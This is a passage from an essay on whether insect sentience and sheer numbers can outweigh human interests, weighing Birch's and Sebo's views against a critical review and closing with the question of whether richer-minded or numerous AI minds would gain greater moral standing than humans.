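The fourth row is a problem for anyone who gives ants the same right as people. On that view, the neighbour must be left to die even if saving him would kill only one ant on the other track. Few people hold so strict a rule even for humans, since most think it permissible to turn a trolley away from five people and onto one. But anyone who relaxes the rule for large enough numbers has to say how many ants are enough.

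Birch (2026), in *Ethics for a large sentient world*, calls this the insect challenge. As O'Brien (2026), in *Ethics for a tragic world*, puts the problem, if insects are sentient and sentience is enough for robust rights against harm, then much of what people do is seriously wrong. Birch's answer is that individual insects can't have such rights, and he gives his reasons in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* (2026):

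1. A minor human interest can't override a robust right.
2. A single insect is almost never more than a minor risk to anyone's health or food.
3. Insects are a serious risk only in large numbers.
4. If people may kill each insect because of what all of them do together, they are not treating any of them as having rights.

Birch compares pest control with killing every dog in a town because the dogs together spread rabies. Pepper (2026), in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*, replies that robust rights can conflict, and that a substantial human interest may sometimes win. Birch's argument is a good one against accepting both insect rights and ordinary pest control, but it can't show which to give up. Someone more confident of the rights could conclude that pest control is wrong.

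If people have rights and insects don't, no number of ants can justify killing the neighbour. But a right not to be killed doesn't entitle anyone to a donor's money. A foundation that funds work on soil animals instead of hospitals doesn't kill anyone, so on this view the totals could still determine how a great deal of money is spent.

Special ties help with a different set of cases. Sebo says that he may feed his own family before yours because he loves them, lives with them and knows how to care for them, but that if his family had an itch and yours had migraines, perhaps he should help yours. Such a tie raises the threshold for outweighing someone. If the neighbour counts as much as a hundred strangers, ten million ants no longer outweigh him, but a billion do. Ties can also favour animals. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, Sebo thinks we may owe more to those we have harmed,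 including nonhuman animals.

Birch draws on Gandhi for a stronger version, in which a duty of care can override the duty not to harm. A parent may hang an insecticide-treated net over a child's bed to prevent malaria, and LSE's *Professor Jonathan Birch explores Gandhi's Ahimsaism, Insects, and Animal Sentience* (2026) discusses whether this differs from large-scale commercial use of pesticides. Pepper objects that a duty of care might then allow someone to kill a million children to save her own. Birch replies that Gandhi also had a commitment to nonviolence, which allows violence only after every peaceful option has failed, and that with other humans the peaceful options almost never run out. O'Brien argues that duties of care don't extend much beyond the people in one's personal and working life, and Birch thinks O'Brien is "pretty much right". The duty can therefore justify using the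 net, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to put eight billion strangers ahead of insects.

Harming also differs from failing to help. Birch's principles in *The Edge of Sentience* forbid causing gratuitous suffering, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that this wording may leave out suffering that people merely fail to prevent. On that reading, people have no duty to rescue worms from fungi or to prevent most other suffering in the soil, but their duties still cover insecticides, insect farms and land clearing. Someone who accepts only a duty not to harm would count only the animals people affect, and their number is still very large.

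### Whether moderate advice follows

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong complain that Birch and Sebo retreat to advice their own principles don't support. They object to Birch's citizens' panels by raising the possibility of a panel with about a hundred insect representatives for every human one, since nothing in his principles clearly justifies giving humans more seats. An ordinary panel would never think it proportionate to demolish London to prevent the insect deaths that happen there every year. The reviewers ask why not, and suggest that a proportional panel, or a visiting alien with no stake in the matter, might disagree. They imagine a philosopher, "Birch¹", who accepts all of Birch's principles and concludes that panels of humans are bound to violate them.

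Adenitire, a legal scholar, makes the related criticism that by looking for principles that people with very different ethical views can share, Birch risks ending up with the least protection they would all accept.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong criticize Sebo more harshly. Sebo recommends policies that benefit humans and nonhumans together, such as ending factory farming, with some sacrifices for nonhumans "while still meeting our own needs". They ask why meeting our own needs should be non-negotiable if the collective interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours. They compare his advice to telling a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often.

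The criticism fits some choices better than others. A radical principle can lead to mild advice when nobody knows how to help, as with the soil treatment, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong allow that Sebo's moderation may rest on facts of this kind. Demolishing London would also be a poor way to help insects if their lives are bad, or if more of them would then live and die on the same land. In the trolley case, however, one can save the colony just by pulling a lever or leaving it alone, so ignorance of how to help can't justify moderation. Doubts about the ants' sentience and the value of their lives remain. Birch would have to reply that proportionality includes more than a sum, and he leaves it largely to the panels to decide what else it includes.

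Mild advice might also be right for reasons neither author gives. In a comment on a blog post about his draft with Sinnott-Armstrong, Schwitzgebel wrote that there is a case for a principled conservatism in the tradition of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, and for caution about spoiling things that are already good. Such caution would be a reason to preserve human institutions even when a calculation against them seemed correct.

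Neither Birch nor Sebo seems to have published a reply to the review, though Sebo partly answers it in an interview he gave before his book came out. He would look for policies that are good for everyone and use them to build knowledge and institutions, then do more as people's abilities grow. He presents the mild advice as a first stage, which fits his view that the limits are temporary. Birch's work on Gandhi, written in answer to other critics, is much less moderate than his panels. He says that animal advocates, himself included, have neglected insects, since many vegans avoid honey but tolerate crops that depend on lethal insecticides. He concludes, without adding up insects, that Gandhi's framework is incompatible with modern industrial economies. He calls this a bitter pill, wishes it were false, and has reservations about the framework. Still, his argument shows that the radical conclusions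 Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong look for don't depend on totals alone.

### A bar that favours humans may favour AI

The simplest way to keep moderate advice is to say that a person's richer mind outranks any number of ants. But as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note, an AI with a richer mind than ours would then outrank us. If it is proportionate to sacrifice ten million ants for one human, it might be proportionate to sacrifice major human interests to spare such an AI a modest harm. They add that people might even have a duty to create such AIs and then "bow out". Birch proposes a "run-ahead principle", under which precautions for AI should keep ahead of what the technology can do.

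Someone could avoid this by treating the bar as a threshold, with equal standing for everyone above it. An AI with a greater mind would then be our equal, just as a genius has no more right to life than anyone else. Critics may object that the threshold falls conveniently just below humans, but a defender can answer that a capacity such as moral reasoning marks a real difference, and that the threshold would admit any machine that had it. But a threshold doesn't protect humanity from being outnumbered. If AI minds above it were easy to copy, ten billion of them would have more standing in total than all living people, and the argument from numbers would apply again even with insects excluded.

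Rights and special ties are better grounds for protecting people than rank is. A right against being sacrificed protects a person against the claims of a superior being as well as those of ten million ants, and parents may put their children first no matter how intelligent machines become. But an AI could appeal to its own special ties, and if it had the same rights, people could not sacrifice it for human benefit either.
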